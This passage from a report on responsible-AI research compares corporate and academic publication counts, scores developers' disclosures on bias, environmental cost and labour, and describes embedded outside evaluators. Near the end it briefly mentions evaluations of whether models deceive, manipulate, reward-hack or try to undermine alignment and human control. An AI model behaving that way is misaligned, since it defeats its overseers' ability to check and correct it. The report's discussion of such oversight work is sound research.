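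Many of the toolkits described fairness as both a social and a technical problem, but offered most of their help to developers and data scientists. They often advised engineers to consult the people a system affects, without explaining how to find those people or what to do if a manager objected. Only one included resources for employees who wanted to organise for more power at work. Many implied that a team could solve its ethical problems by adding the right tool or discussion to its existing process, without changing the business model.

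Wong and colleagues selected the toolkits for variety, so their counts don't describe all toolkits. They also acknowledge looking for gaps between companies' statements about ethics and their actions. One toolkit, Fairlearn, has since added material from social science. However, *The ethico-politics of design toolkits*, which draws on several earlier reviews, also concludes that most toolkits are based on too narrow an idea of ethics to bring about much change.

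In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) trained software on about 1,000 hand-labelled sentences to recognise social concerns, then applied it to 101,919 AI papers from 2014 to 2024. Only 12% of the papers had a main research question about society. The proportion was 8% for teams of only computer scientists and engineers, and 35% for teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars but no natural scientists. Yet the computer science teams' share of all sentences expressing social concerns rose from 49.0% to 71.2%, while the share from those mixed teams fell from 25.7% to 3.8%.

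Computer scientists evidently do study society, but increasingly without help from people trained to do so. Markus and colleagues count medical imaging and translation as social topics alongside fairness, so their figures don't show how much of this work involves questioning a system's purpose.

### Why researchers favour technical fixes

Researchers can publish a technical fix quickly because they can test it on an existing dataset without recruiting anyone, while research with human participants can take months. Reviewers can also judge the result easily. According to Birhane and colleagues, some reviewers think a method must beat every earlier one to be published. Few of the papers the team read criticised a standard dataset or claimed credit for applying an existing method to a new area.

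*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues that the emphasis on performance leads later researchers to pursue it too. Newcomers who want to publish have to compare their methods with previous ones, and the easiest way is to use the datasets and scores that earlier researchers chose.

Training has a similar effect. Programmers learn to value code that works anywhere, which Selbst and colleagues identify as a cause of the portability trap. Donig observes in *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* that computer science students learn to optimise models, policy students learn about regulation and ethics students learn moral theory, but few learn to combine them. A graduate who can reduce a model's error rate may not know how to interview a welfare applicant.

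Companies have their own reason to prefer technical fixes, since they can release one without giving up a product. Donig points out that an engineer can reduce some discriminatory output but can't change a business model that rewards engagement over accuracy. In *Social worlds analysis of AI ethics*, Kennedy goes further, arguing that academics concentrate on bias partly because industry controls much of the money, data and computing power they need. In *Beyond Fairness Metrics*, Chen, Storchan and Kurshan (2021) cite a finding that 58% of faculty at four prominent universities had received financial support from technology companies.

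Funding on that scale creates a conflict of interest, but the figure doesn't show that the money changed what anyone studied. Academics might have chosen bias anyway, because it is measurable and often illegal. Some people in industry also want broader research. Chen and colleagues, two of whom worked at the bank J.P. Morgan, complain that academics focus on narrow fairness measures when the practical obstacles include inconsistent regulation, poor data and conflicting business goals. A stronger test of Kennedy's argument would compare the topics similar researchers chose before and after they received company money.

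### What technical fixes do well

A better model can spare many people harm, although critics can make technical work sound like a distraction. Suppose the city in the example buys more representative data, and the share of correct applications that the model flags falls from 15% to 10% in both groups. The number of people who wait needlessly drops from 1,350 to 900. If 50 cities of the same size use the software, one update spares 22,500 people a needless wait, whereas opponents of the policy itself might have to persuade each city separately.

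In Cowgill and colleagues' experiment, engineers who received representative data built less biased models, which supports the idea that better data can help. Other people can also check a technical fix. Amsterdam's officials had a measure of bias before the pilot began, so they could see that their revision had not worked well enough. A general promise to treat applicants with respect would have been much harder to test.

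Some ethics advice is too vague to use, as engineers complain. One of the toolkits that Wong and colleagues studied recommends "people-centered, partnerships-driven, and power-aware" community engagement. They note that the toolkit gives no strategy for becoming aware of power or taking it into account.

Rejecting a model doesn't remove the bias of the people who would otherwise decide. Selbst and colleagues acknowledge that probation officers and judges can be biased without any software. If caseworkers alone would wrongly investigate 2,000 people, a model that wrongly flags 1,350 may be an improvement, provided the caseworkers don't add their own mistakes to the model's. Critics of a system therefore need to measure how it compares with what it would replace.

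### Where the two approaches need each other

Social research can reveal which harm engineers should measure. In the welfare example, interviews might show that applicants can tolerate an investigation but not four weeks without money. The city could then keep paying people while it investigates them, which would end the delay for all 1,350 without changing the model. It would have to recover some payments from people who were not entitled to them. Engineers could estimate how many payments that would involve and whether a more accurate model would reduce the cost.

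Projects that involve affected people can also lack technical methods, and may miss a large difference in error rates between groups because nobody calculated it. In a survey of public health researchers who use machine learning, *From Awareness to Action* (2026) found that 64% reported at least moderate inclusion of diverse stakeholders in project design, but 58% said their projects had defined fairness minimally or not at all. Formal fairness measures were rare.

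Selbst and colleagues suggest that engineers model at least one social element, such as an institution or a human decision, along with the technical one. They don't expect engineers to model all of society, because that would make abstraction useless. For the welfare model, engineers could have given caseworkers a sample of old applications and measured error rates after the caseworkers had accepted or dismissed each flag. This would have caught the difference between 540 women and 405 men, but it would also have taken the caseworkers' time.

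*The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) describes a tool that tries to combine the two approaches. It guides project managers through technical choices and helps them decide when fairness methods are useful, on the grounds that a system without errors or bias can still be harmful. A company that uses such a tool needs engineers to measure the errors, people who understand the setting to interpret them, and a manager with the authority to cancel the project, as Amsterdam's officials did.

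## Counts of what companies publish

Anyone can look up the research papers a company has published, sort them by topic and compare the totals with a university's. Such counts can cover hundreds of companies, far more than interviews can. Researchers who have done this find that most companies publish little or nothing on ethics, and that the largest AI developers concentrate on alignment and testing. A company's spending on each subject is much harder to infer, because companies keep some research secret and much of their ethics work never leads to a paper.

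### How researchers count and label papers

The number of papers on a topic can rise while the topic's share of all papers falls. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted 992 responsible-AI papers at leading AI conferences in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, an increase of 28.8%. Over the same period, the number of papers on all topics grew by 35% at the ten conferences that Silva and Oduro studied. The comparison is rough because the two sets of conferences differ, but responsible AI's share of the field may have fallen slightly.

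Counting papers by subject also requires deciding what each one is about. The simplest method is to search titles and abstracts for words such as "fairness". Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, point out that this would wrongly include a paper on sharing Wi-Fi capacity fairly. Roytburg and Miller tested their own keywords on 225 papers they had labelled by hand. The ethics keywords found 80% of the ethics papers but also matched 56% of papers on other subjects. To remove these false matches, they had a language model read each matching title and abstract. On a sample of 120 papers, the model agreed with each of two human readers at least 90% of the time.

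Even a careful reader depends on the words the company chose. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) examines references to ethics in 30 publications that OpenAI wrote or co-wrote. The word appears most often, 12 times, in a 2020 paper on trustworthy AI development. In publications for wider audiences, OpenAI largely replaced the language of ethics with the language of safety. If a company calls a test for racial bias a safety test, a count may record it as safety work instead of ethics work.

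### Corporate research up to 2022

Ahmed and colleagues made the largest count of corporate research on responsible AI. They found 1,771 companies that held at least one American AI patent, then collected the 679,919 papers these companies had published on any subject between 2010 and 2022. For comparison, they collected about 5.3 million papers from 100 leading universities. They trained software to recognise responsible-AI papers, using papers from three ethics conferences as examples, and checked 500 of its decisions by hand, of which 92.4% were correct. Software can be accurate overall and still make many mistakes on a rare topic, but a keyword search and a language model produced the same general pattern.

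In a summary with the same title as the study, Ahmed (2024) reported that 11.2% of the 519 companies that published AI research took part in responsible-AI research, and that 3.3% of the 1,771 patent holders showed "meaningful engagement" with it. Both percentages come to about 58 companies, so they are the same finding with different denominators. The 3.3% is low partly because 1,252 of the patent holders published no AI research. For example, a manufacturer with a single AI patent for a washing machine may have no research department.

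In the January 2026 revision of the paper, Ahmed and colleagues report a much higher figure, with 34.5% of the 519 companies, or about 179, publishing at least one responsible-AI paper. The earlier figure probably used a stricter threshold. The 2024 summary also put the share of patent holders with no engagement at roughly 90%, which would leave about 177 companies with some, almost the same as the revised number. On this reading, about 58 of the roughly 179 companies published enough to count as meaningfully engaged.

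Companies were also less visible at ethics conferences. More than 250 companies presented papers at each of ten general AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, compared with 33 at FAccT, 28 at AIES and six at EAAMO, a small conference on equity and access. These numbers exaggerate the difference, since the three ethics conferences published only 851 papers in those years and the general ones published 63,526. The share of papers with a company author, a fairer measure, stayed between about 20% and 23% at the ethics conferences while rising from 29% to 37% at the general ones.

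Companies also vary widely around the averages. IBM, Google and Microsoft published on responsible AI at rates similar to those of elite universities. Half of the 50 most-cited papers from the ethics conferences had at least one industry author.

Ahmed and colleagues compared the topics of 391 papers written only by company researchers with those of 10,408 written only by academics. Company researchers wrote more about explaining a model's decisions and about fairness algorithms, while academics wrote more about human rights, moral questions and environmental harm. Both groups were interested in privacy. The difference fits the preference for technical mitigations that reviews of computer science have found, and the economic prediction that companies will favour work that improves a product.

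Ahmed and colleagues then looked for signs that companies used the research. American patents cited 88 of the companies' responsible-AI papers and 7,532 of their conventional AI papers. This comparison may overstate the neglect, because there were far fewer responsible-AI papers to cite. If companies published 200 papers on fairness and 10,000 on other AI topics, and patents cited half of each, the totals would be 100 and 5,000 even though inventors had found the two kinds equally useful. Much ethics research also leads to results a company couldn't patent, such as a decision to pay annotators more or not to sell a product.

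These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The data end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most of the 1,771 companies do not develop frontier models. The study also counts some technical safety work as "responsible AI", so the figures can't show how companies divided their attention between technical safety and other responsible AI work.

### Five companies and six universities

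Strauss and colleagues studied the leading developers more directly in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had an author at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI, or at one of six American universities: Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. The collection includes research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites but not the system cards they publish with their models.

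Keyword filtering and then a language model narrowed these to 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. The model also put each paper into one of eight categories, such as alignment, testing and evaluation, or ethics and bias.

Because companies and universities often write papers together, Strauss and colleagues split the credit for each paper by each institution's share of the authors. If three people at Google DeepMind and one at Stanford wrote a paper, DeepMind would get 0.75 of it and Stanford 0.25. The method treats all authors as equal contributors, but it stops an institution from getting full credit for a paper that mostly other people wrote. Without splitting, the universities had 795 safety and reliability papers and the companies 383, a ratio of 2.1 to 1. Splitting reduced the counts to 438 and 255, a ratio of 1.7 to 1.

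After this adjustment, safety and reliability made up about one in six of the companies' generative AI papers and one in eight of the universities'. The companies therefore did not neglect the field as a whole. Their safety and reliability work was concentrated in alignment and in testing and evaluation, which both grew quickly, and little of it concerned what happens after people start using a product.

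Research on bias declined at the companies. Strauss and colleagues say in their summary that only academic researchers now pay attention to ethics and bias, but in their detailed results they call such research far more prominent in universities. Their method may also have exaggerated the decline, because each paper could have only one label. The language model might have labeled a new test for racial bias as testing and evaluation, for example. Strauss and colleagues also observe that companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality, to be corrected before release, so some work on bias may have moved into the alignment category.

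They also searched all the generative AI papers, not just those on safety and reliability, for words linked to high-risk uses and harms. These words appeared in 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. The table adjusts for authorship and for the universities' larger output.

| Subject of the keywords | Company papers | Per 1,000 company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
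|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as false statements and coding errors | 24 | 16 | 28 | 8 |
| Medicine | 9 | 6 | 53 | 15 |
| Finance | 9 | 6 | 36 | 10 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 5 | 53 | 15 |
| Audits, model cards and other disclosure | 7 | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and reward hacking | 6 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 5 | 3 | 16 | 4 |
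| Copyright | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Relative to their output, companies published about twice as often as universities on accuracy and about a third as often on misinformation. Economic theory would predict this, because customers notice when a chatbot gets a fact wrong, while misinformation mostly harms people who never bought the product. But the counts are so small that four more company papers on misinformation would have raised the companies' total on that topic by half.

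The keywords also identify research on harm only loosely. Only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones counted as safety and reliability research. The rest could include papers on models that predict share prices or summarise doctors' notes, so some of the universities' lead may come from building applications in finance and medicine rather than studying the risks.

The academic share is small too, with 94% of university papers mentioning none of these subjects. Universities don't sell chatbots, so fear of losing sales can't directly explain this. Strauss and colleagues emphasise that outsiders can't see how people use commercial models. If that is the main obstacle, companies are partly responsible for the gap in academic research as well as in their own. Academics may also avoid these subjects because studies of real users are slow and expensive.

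Google DeepMind produced 969 of the companies' 1,527 papers after the adjustment, compared with 64 from OpenAI and 62 from Anthropic. The corporate figures therefore mostly describe one company, and a change in Google's publishing policy could look like a change in the whole industry. The count for Meta is probably too low, because nobody collected papers from its website.

OpenAI's papers averaged 278 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. For safety and reliability work, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities. The three companies' choice of topics may therefore influence what other researchers study, even though universities publish more papers.

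### Ethics and safety across the whole field

Universities may do the research that companies leave out, so a gap at companies need not mean a gap in research overall. Two studies have counted ethics and safety papers at major conferences, regardless of where the authors worked.

| | Roytburg and Miller | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|
| Papers screened | 102,329 from 12 venues | 69,290 from 10 conferences |
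| Years | 2020–25, but without NeurIPS and ICML for 2025 | 2020–25 |
| Ethics papers | 2,959 | 4,226 |
| Safety papers | 2,874 | 2,182 |
| Mixed papers | 609 | No such category |
| Robustness and explainability | Count as safety | Mostly in a separate category |

Roytburg and Miller found almost as many safety papers as ethics papers, while Silva and Oduro found nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers. The main reason for the difference is that Silva and Oduro limited safety to work on highly capable systems, such as aligning them or preventing their misuse. Their ethics category also contains 949 papers on privacy, many of which another researcher might have counted as security. Neither study supports the idea that ethics research as a whole is much smaller than safety research.

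The balance has changed quickly, however. In Silva and Oduro's count, safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, while ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, so safety overtook ethics in 2025 even under the narrower definition. Its lead was much larger at the general AI and language conferences, with 1,255 papers to 836.

Ethics research stayed between 5% and 7% of all papers as safety research grew. This is some evidence that safety research has not crowded out ethics research, though ethics might have grown faster if safety had attracted less interest.

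The choice of sources also affects the result. FAccT and AIES supplied 1,349 of Roytburg and Miller's 6,442 papers, but neither study covers the websites and forums where safety researchers often publish. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to gather safety papers for their own comparison from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A count of conference papers therefore probably misses more safety research than ethics research, including some of the companies' own safety work.

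"Ethics" is also a broad label, so there can be plenty of ethics research overall but very little on some kinds of social harm. Fairness and privacy account for 65% of the ethics papers in Silva and Oduro's study. Only 58 of the 4,226 papers are mainly about labour and data work, and 33 about environmental and societal impact.

Universities can fill gaps left by companies more easily if the fields of AI safety and AI ethics share what they learn. Roytburg and Miller studied the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in their collection and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within a single field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a similar separation in what papers discuss. They had a language model score how much each paper engaged with the other field, and 95.4% fell into the group that did not engage with it.

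The separation is real but less complete than these percentages suggest. About half of the authors in Roytburg and Miller's network had published work that matched keywords from both fields. Chains of up to five collaborations connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, fewer than the 21.5% expected by chance. But such chains connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so ethics researchers were no closer to one another than to people in safety. Many good papers also have no reason to discuss the other field, such as a study of how well speech recognition handles regional accents.

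Academic research can't replace a company's work on its own products, so the counts show only that plenty of research on discrimination is available to companies.

### From papers to spending

The number of papers a company publishes on a topic depends on three things:

papers = spending × share of spending that goes to published research ÷ cost per paper

Suppose a company spends $20 million on technical safety and $20 million on social-impact work. It devotes 40% of the safety budget to published research, at $400,000 a paper, and publishes 20 papers. Most of its social-impact staff review products, so only 10% of that budget goes to published research, at $500,000 a paper, and it publishes four. A count of papers would show five times as much safety work, although the two budgets are equal. To infer spending from papers, a researcher would need to know the share of each budget that goes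 to published research and the cost per paper, and companies don't report either.

The share of work that companies publish has probably fallen. Strauss and colleagues counted far fewer papers from Google DeepMind in 2024 than in 2023, and they cite press reports that the company may have held back research for competitive reasons. But their counts for Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also fell. Universities don't have the same competitive reason to hold back research, so some of the fall may have another cause, such as delays in adding papers to the database.

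Secrecy distorts the comparison between topics only when it affects some topics more than others. If a company published half as much on every topic, each topic's share of its papers would stay the same. But there are reasons to expect uneven secrecy in both directions. A company may hide evidence of bias because a rejected applicant could use it in court, and it may also hide an alignment method that makes its chatbot better than a rival's.

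Much ethics work would never become a paper, even at a completely open company, so staff can spend years on it without adding much to a publication count. Ahmed and colleagues give several examples of such work. Salesforce set up an Office of Ethical and Humane Use in 2018 and has product teams think through the possible consequences of what they build. SAP has an internal ethics committee and an outside advisory panel, and obtained certification for how it manages AI. IBM released a free toolkit with more than 70 fairness measures.

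Technical safety work can go unpublished too. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro found, only 11 were mainly about testing for dangerous capabilities and one was mainly about biological risk, although both subjects are central to frontier developers' safety frameworks. Developers do run such tests, but they usually report the results in documents that conference counts leave out, so judging spending by these papers would wrongly suggest that hardly anyone pays for the tests.

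The cost of a paper varies just as widely. Silva and Oduro found that about 1% of safety papers and 10% of ethics papers involved studies of people, so the average ethics paper may need more money for participants and the average safety paper more computing power. Costs also vary greatly within each field. Active Site's $1.9 million trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work could count as one paper, as could an experiment that one researcher ran in a week on a free model.

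Some papers may also make a company look more committed than it is. Ahmed and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies publish on responsible AI partly to influence regulators or improve their reputation, not to guide their products. A company with that aim might fund a few visible papers and ignore their findings.

Counts are most useful for following one company over time with the same method. If a developer published ten papers a year on bias and then stopped while its other research continued, something probably changed. It may have cut the team, moved the researchers into product work, started calling the subject alignment, or started following legal advice not to publish. Only the first is clearly a cut in spending, so the decline in bias papers from the largest developers is a reason to look at their staffing but doesn't prove that they spend less.

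## Studies of what developers test and disclose

Because developers report many of their tests outside research papers, researchers have also examined the model cards, technical reports and blog posts that accompany new models. They find that developers disclose little about social impact and that outsiders provide only some of the missing information.

### How the main study scored reports

Between July and October 2025, Reuel and colleagues collected the documents that developers had released with 186 models. They also found 248 later sources, mostly academic papers and leaderboards (public rankings of models). Outsiders produced 211 of these, while developers produced 17 about their own models and 20 that tested both their own and other companies' models.

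The researchers scored each release report from 0 to 3 in seven categories, according to how much detail it gave:

- 0: nothing about the category
- 1: a vague mention, such as "we check for bias"
- 2: a concrete result, such as a score on a named test, with little about the method
- 3: enough detail for a reader to understand the test and perhaps repeat it

For environmental and financial cost, a developer could earn a score of 1 just by reporting which computer chips it used and how long they ran, since readers could estimate the cost from these details.

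Sixteen volunteers did the scoring. Two of them independently scored each of 390 items, and they gave exactly the same score 85% of the time. Some of the researchers had worked on models or tests in the study. They disclose this conflict of interest and say they treated all the material the same way.

The table gives an example from each category. The percentages cover all 186 release reports, and the average scores cover only those from companies.

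| Category | Example of a question | Release reports that mention it | Average score, companies | Results from outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | Does the model assume that nurses are women? | 33% | 0.76 | 465 |
| Sensitive content | Does it produce hate speech? | 50% | 0.97 | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance | Is it less accurate in Swahili than in English? | 35% | 0.70 | 386 |
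| Environmental cost | How much carbon did training emit? | 41% | 0.59 | 154 |
| Privacy | Does it repeat personal details from its training text? | 17% | 0.30 | 162 |
| Financial cost | What did the computing cost? | 46% | 0.51 | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | What did annotators earn? | 8% | 0.13 | 0 |

Labour had the least coverage. Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06%) mentioned the people who label data or moderate content, and the researchers found no outside evaluation of any model on this subject.

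Developers also differed widely. Google averaged 1.30 across the seven categories, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51, while xAI scored zero in every category for all three of its models. Some developers' scores varied widely between categories, which their averages don't show. Meta scored 2.75 on environmental cost but zero on labour, and Anthropic scored 1.22 on bias but zero on environmental cost.

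### What the averages include

Reuel and colleagues report an average of 0.77 for developers' own reporting and 2.64 for third parties. Elsewhere they give companies an average of 0.56. The two developer figures differ because they cover different documents. The study's published counts indicate that the 0.77 includes results developers released after the model, which tended to be more detailed. Reports published alongside a model have an average of about 0.56, both for companies alone and for all developers.

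The comparison with third parties also counts omissions only against developers. A release report that omits privacy scores 0 on it, while an outside researcher who never studies privacy adds no score. About 67% of the release-report scores were zeros. Where developers did mention a subject, they averaged about 1.7 (0.56 ÷ 0.33). A little over half the gap between the developers' overall average of 0.56 and the third-party average of 2.64 therefore comes from omissions, and the rest from thinner detail.

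Some of the remaining difference comes from the kind of document. Reuel and colleagues generally included only outside papers that had passed peer review, and reviewers expect a full account of the method. A study that tested 20 models could also count 20 times. The 2.64 is therefore evidence that outsiders explain their tests well, but not that they test everything that matters. Reuel and colleagues write in the main text that the gap between developers and outsiders persists in all seven categories, but their statistical results support this for only six, because there was no outside work on labour to compare.

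Outsiders published 101 results on sensitive content in Anthropic's models but none on the models' environmental impact, which they would need information from the company to assess. Most outside work covered popular American and Chinese models, so a less popular model may get little scrutiny from anyone.

### Falling disclosure and a partial recovery

Developers disclosed less over time, particularly about the environment. The averages below combine the study's quarterly figures for release reports, weighted by the number of models.

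| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | January–June 2025 | July–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 17 | 38 | 74 | 36 | 11 |
| Bias | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.09 |
| Sensitive content | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 1.36 |
| Environmental cost | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| All seven categories | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.66 |

Some of this decline could reflect a change in who releases models. Universities and nonprofits reported more on environmental impact than companies did, so the average would fall if companies released a larger share of the models. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines when they followed individual developers. Meta described its bias tests in detail for OPT and its first two Llama models, but only vaguely for its most recent release. Google and Anthropic showed similar trends.

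Reporting on bias, sensitive content and privacy recovered in the third quarter of 2025, but reporting on environmental cost did not, and none of the 11 release reports mentioned labour. With so few reports, raising one report's score from 0 to 3 in a category would increase that category's average for the quarter by 0.27, so the recovery may be due to a few thorough developers.

### The tests available by the end of 2023

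A developer can report a test result only if a suitable test exists or somebody creates one. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and December 2023 and found three gaps. The researchers, who worked at Google DeepMind, defined safety to include discrimination, labour and environmental harm.

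Most evaluations examined only text. The team found four for audio and none for video, although AI systems could already produce convincing speech and music. Few evaluations covered malicious use, threats to people's autonomy, or socioeconomic and environmental harm. Most examined a model's output without studying how people used the system or how it affected society.

Even popular subjects had narrow coverage. Of 95 evaluations of toxic output and unfair representation, 23% measured whether a model associated occupations with men or women. Two well-known tests of this kind, Winogender and WinoBias, originally measured bias only in how a system works out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers later used them as general tests of bias in language models, and OpenAI adapted the idea to test its image generator DALL-E 2. Reusing tests saves time, but a model could pass these and still produce insulting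 descriptions of disabled people or religious minorities.

Companies' priorities may have influenced which tests existed. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 16 experts from AI developers, evaluation companies, universities and civil society for *Under the radar?* (2024). It concluded that evaluations seemed to serve corporate needs or academic curiosity more than the public or regulators. Interviewees said that results did not always change a company's practices or its decision to release a model.

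Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, and new tests have appeared since. The studies still show that some gaps in developers' reports began because the available methods had gaps.

### Subjects that are hard to measure and subjects that developers drop

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people in September and October 2025 to learn why developers report so little. The paper describes them as representatives of for-profit and nonprofit developers, but its appendix lists five people at for-profit companies, two at nonprofits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation. The researchers found the interviewees through professional contacts and showed them charts of the reporting trends before asking for explanations. The interviews therefore suggest possible reasons but can't establish how common each one is.

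Sensitive content gets the most attention partly because it is easier to measure. One company employee said that people know more about how to test for it and that it is easier to define once the tester has chosen a cultural setting. A university researcher said that companies already manage toxic output as a reputational risk but see less reputational danger in bias or unequal performance. A racist answer can embarrass a company as soon as a user posts it online, while a slightly higher error rate for one group may go unnoticed for years.

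Environmental cost is the clearest example of a subject that developers stopped reporting. They evidently could report it, since they had done so in detail in 2022. One company employee called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies stayed silent to avoid looking bad. There are also real difficulties. Another employee explained that converting energy use into environmental impact depends on a data centre's location, which some computing providers won't reveal. But a developer could still publish its electricity use and say which information was missing.

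Measurement problems and company priorities both limit what developers report about bias. The university researcher said that bias depends heavily on context and that suitable evaluations don't exist. Rauh and colleagues likewise found that existing tests were narrow. Yet outsiders produced 465 results on bias, so a developer that wants to report something has many tests to choose from. An employee who works on model design said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that the company downplayed it because of the political climate.

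Reuel and colleagues attribute the lack of reporting on privacy and labour mainly to a lack of reliable methods. This explanation is more convincing for privacy than for labour. A tester can search a model's output for personal details, but finding none doesn't prove that the model will never reveal any. Psychological harm to moderators is also difficult to measure, but much of the relevant information about labour requires no test. A developer can ask its contractors how many people labelled the data, where they worked and what they earned. The paper lists published standards for judging such work, including the Oxford Internet Institute's Fairwork principles.

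The same employee who described bias as a low priority said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." This is close to what economic theory predicts, though it is one person's account. A nonprofit employee cited a shortage of research staff instead. A law requiring disclosure could overcome a company's reluctance, but a small nonprofit might also need money or a ready-made test.

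### Why a missing report does not prove missing work

The employee who said the company downplayed bias also said it considered bias "to a reasonable extent". If so, the company's reports would understate its work on bias. Developers may also publish results late. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report and published fairness results for the model a year and a half later. Information about the environmental impact of Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large appeared between six months and a year and a half after release.

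Like publication counts, the scores can therefore rank a developer that spends less above one that spends more. A developer that runs a free public test in an afternoon and publishes the result scores 2, while one that pays a team of five but publishes nothing scores 0. Reuel and colleagues measured how fully developers described their tests, not whether the tests were sound or what they cost.

If a developer publishes no test results, that is weak evidence of a problem. A developer with good results has a reason to publish them, so one that publishes nothing is somewhat more likely to have skipped the test or disliked the outcome. It may also fear lawsuits or political criticism, whatever the results were. Whatever the reason, customers and regulators have no results to use.

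The study also can't show whether developers report less about social impact than about technical safety. Reuel and colleagues left out evaluations by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute because these covered other subjects, such as biological weapons. A fair comparison would apply the same 0–3 scale to both kinds of work in the same documents. If Anthropic's reports averaged 0.5 on social impact and 2.5 on technical safety, that would be good evidence that the company discloses less about social impact, but not that it spends less on it.

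### Who runs and pays for evaluations

Developers do most of the testing that they report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, identified who ran each of 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, which are similar to model cards. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations internally, and outside evaluators ran the other 166 or so, just over two per card.

This is consistent with the large number of outside results that Reuel and colleagues found, because academics often test a model after its release, without the developer's involvement, and those results never appear in the system card. The outside evaluations in the cards came from a small group of organisations that worked with several developers. These organisations got their money from a few philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and some received funding from the developers whose models they helped evaluate.

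Such funding creates a conflict of interest, since an evaluator that publishes harsh findings may lose a customer. It can also influence which subjects evaluators study, even if no one alters a result. If the few funders care most about catastrophic risks, evaluators will hire specialists in those risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular among the small number of private evaluators, and notes that such organisations often concentrate on particular risks.

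Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, because philanthropic support is unpredictable and too small. The fund would make evaluators less dependent on any one developer, but it would help social-impact work only if its managers chose to pay for such work.

### What the embedded assessors examine

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Such evaluators could, in principle, check work that a company doesn't publish. The table lists the subjects the companies and evaluators have announced.

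| Developer | Assessor | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risk assessments, including how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own AI research |
| Anthropic | Accenture | Attacks on models to find faults, alignment and safeguards |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their alignment or human control |
| OpenAI | Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
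| OpenAI | METR and Goodfire | Parts of a programme on alignment, safeguards and monitoring |

Nearly all of this is technical safety. Manipulation is also a social harm, and tests of safeguards may cover hateful content, but the list omits discrimination, labour conditions and environmental impact. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks.

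Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That averages at least $200 million a year each, though this is planned spending. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it but says pooled or government funding would be better.

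OpenAI is piloting embedded assessments by outside evaluators. Apollo Research will place six staff at OpenAI for four months to study models during training, testing and internal use, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for access, disputes and publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot seems much more restrictive than the employee-level access chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but considers the chosen assessors credible and their investigations valuable.

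Even an assessor with broad access may be unable to publish what it learns. Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the company cannot veto their conclusions. But it can require redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster.

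There is a reasonable case for starting with technical safety, because outsiders can already test a released model for bias but can't watch a model during training or see how the company uses it before release. The same argument applies to some social-impact work, because only someone with inside access can verify a developer's electricity use, the origin of its training data or the pay in its contracts with labelling companies. These are among the subjects developers disclose least about.

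Anthropic says it is in early discussions with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, is one of Reuel's co-authors and led the work that defined the study's seven categories. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports Solaiman's view that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. An agreement could bring social-impact work into Anthropic's programme if the two companies agree to include it.

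## Records of staffing, budgets and reorganisations

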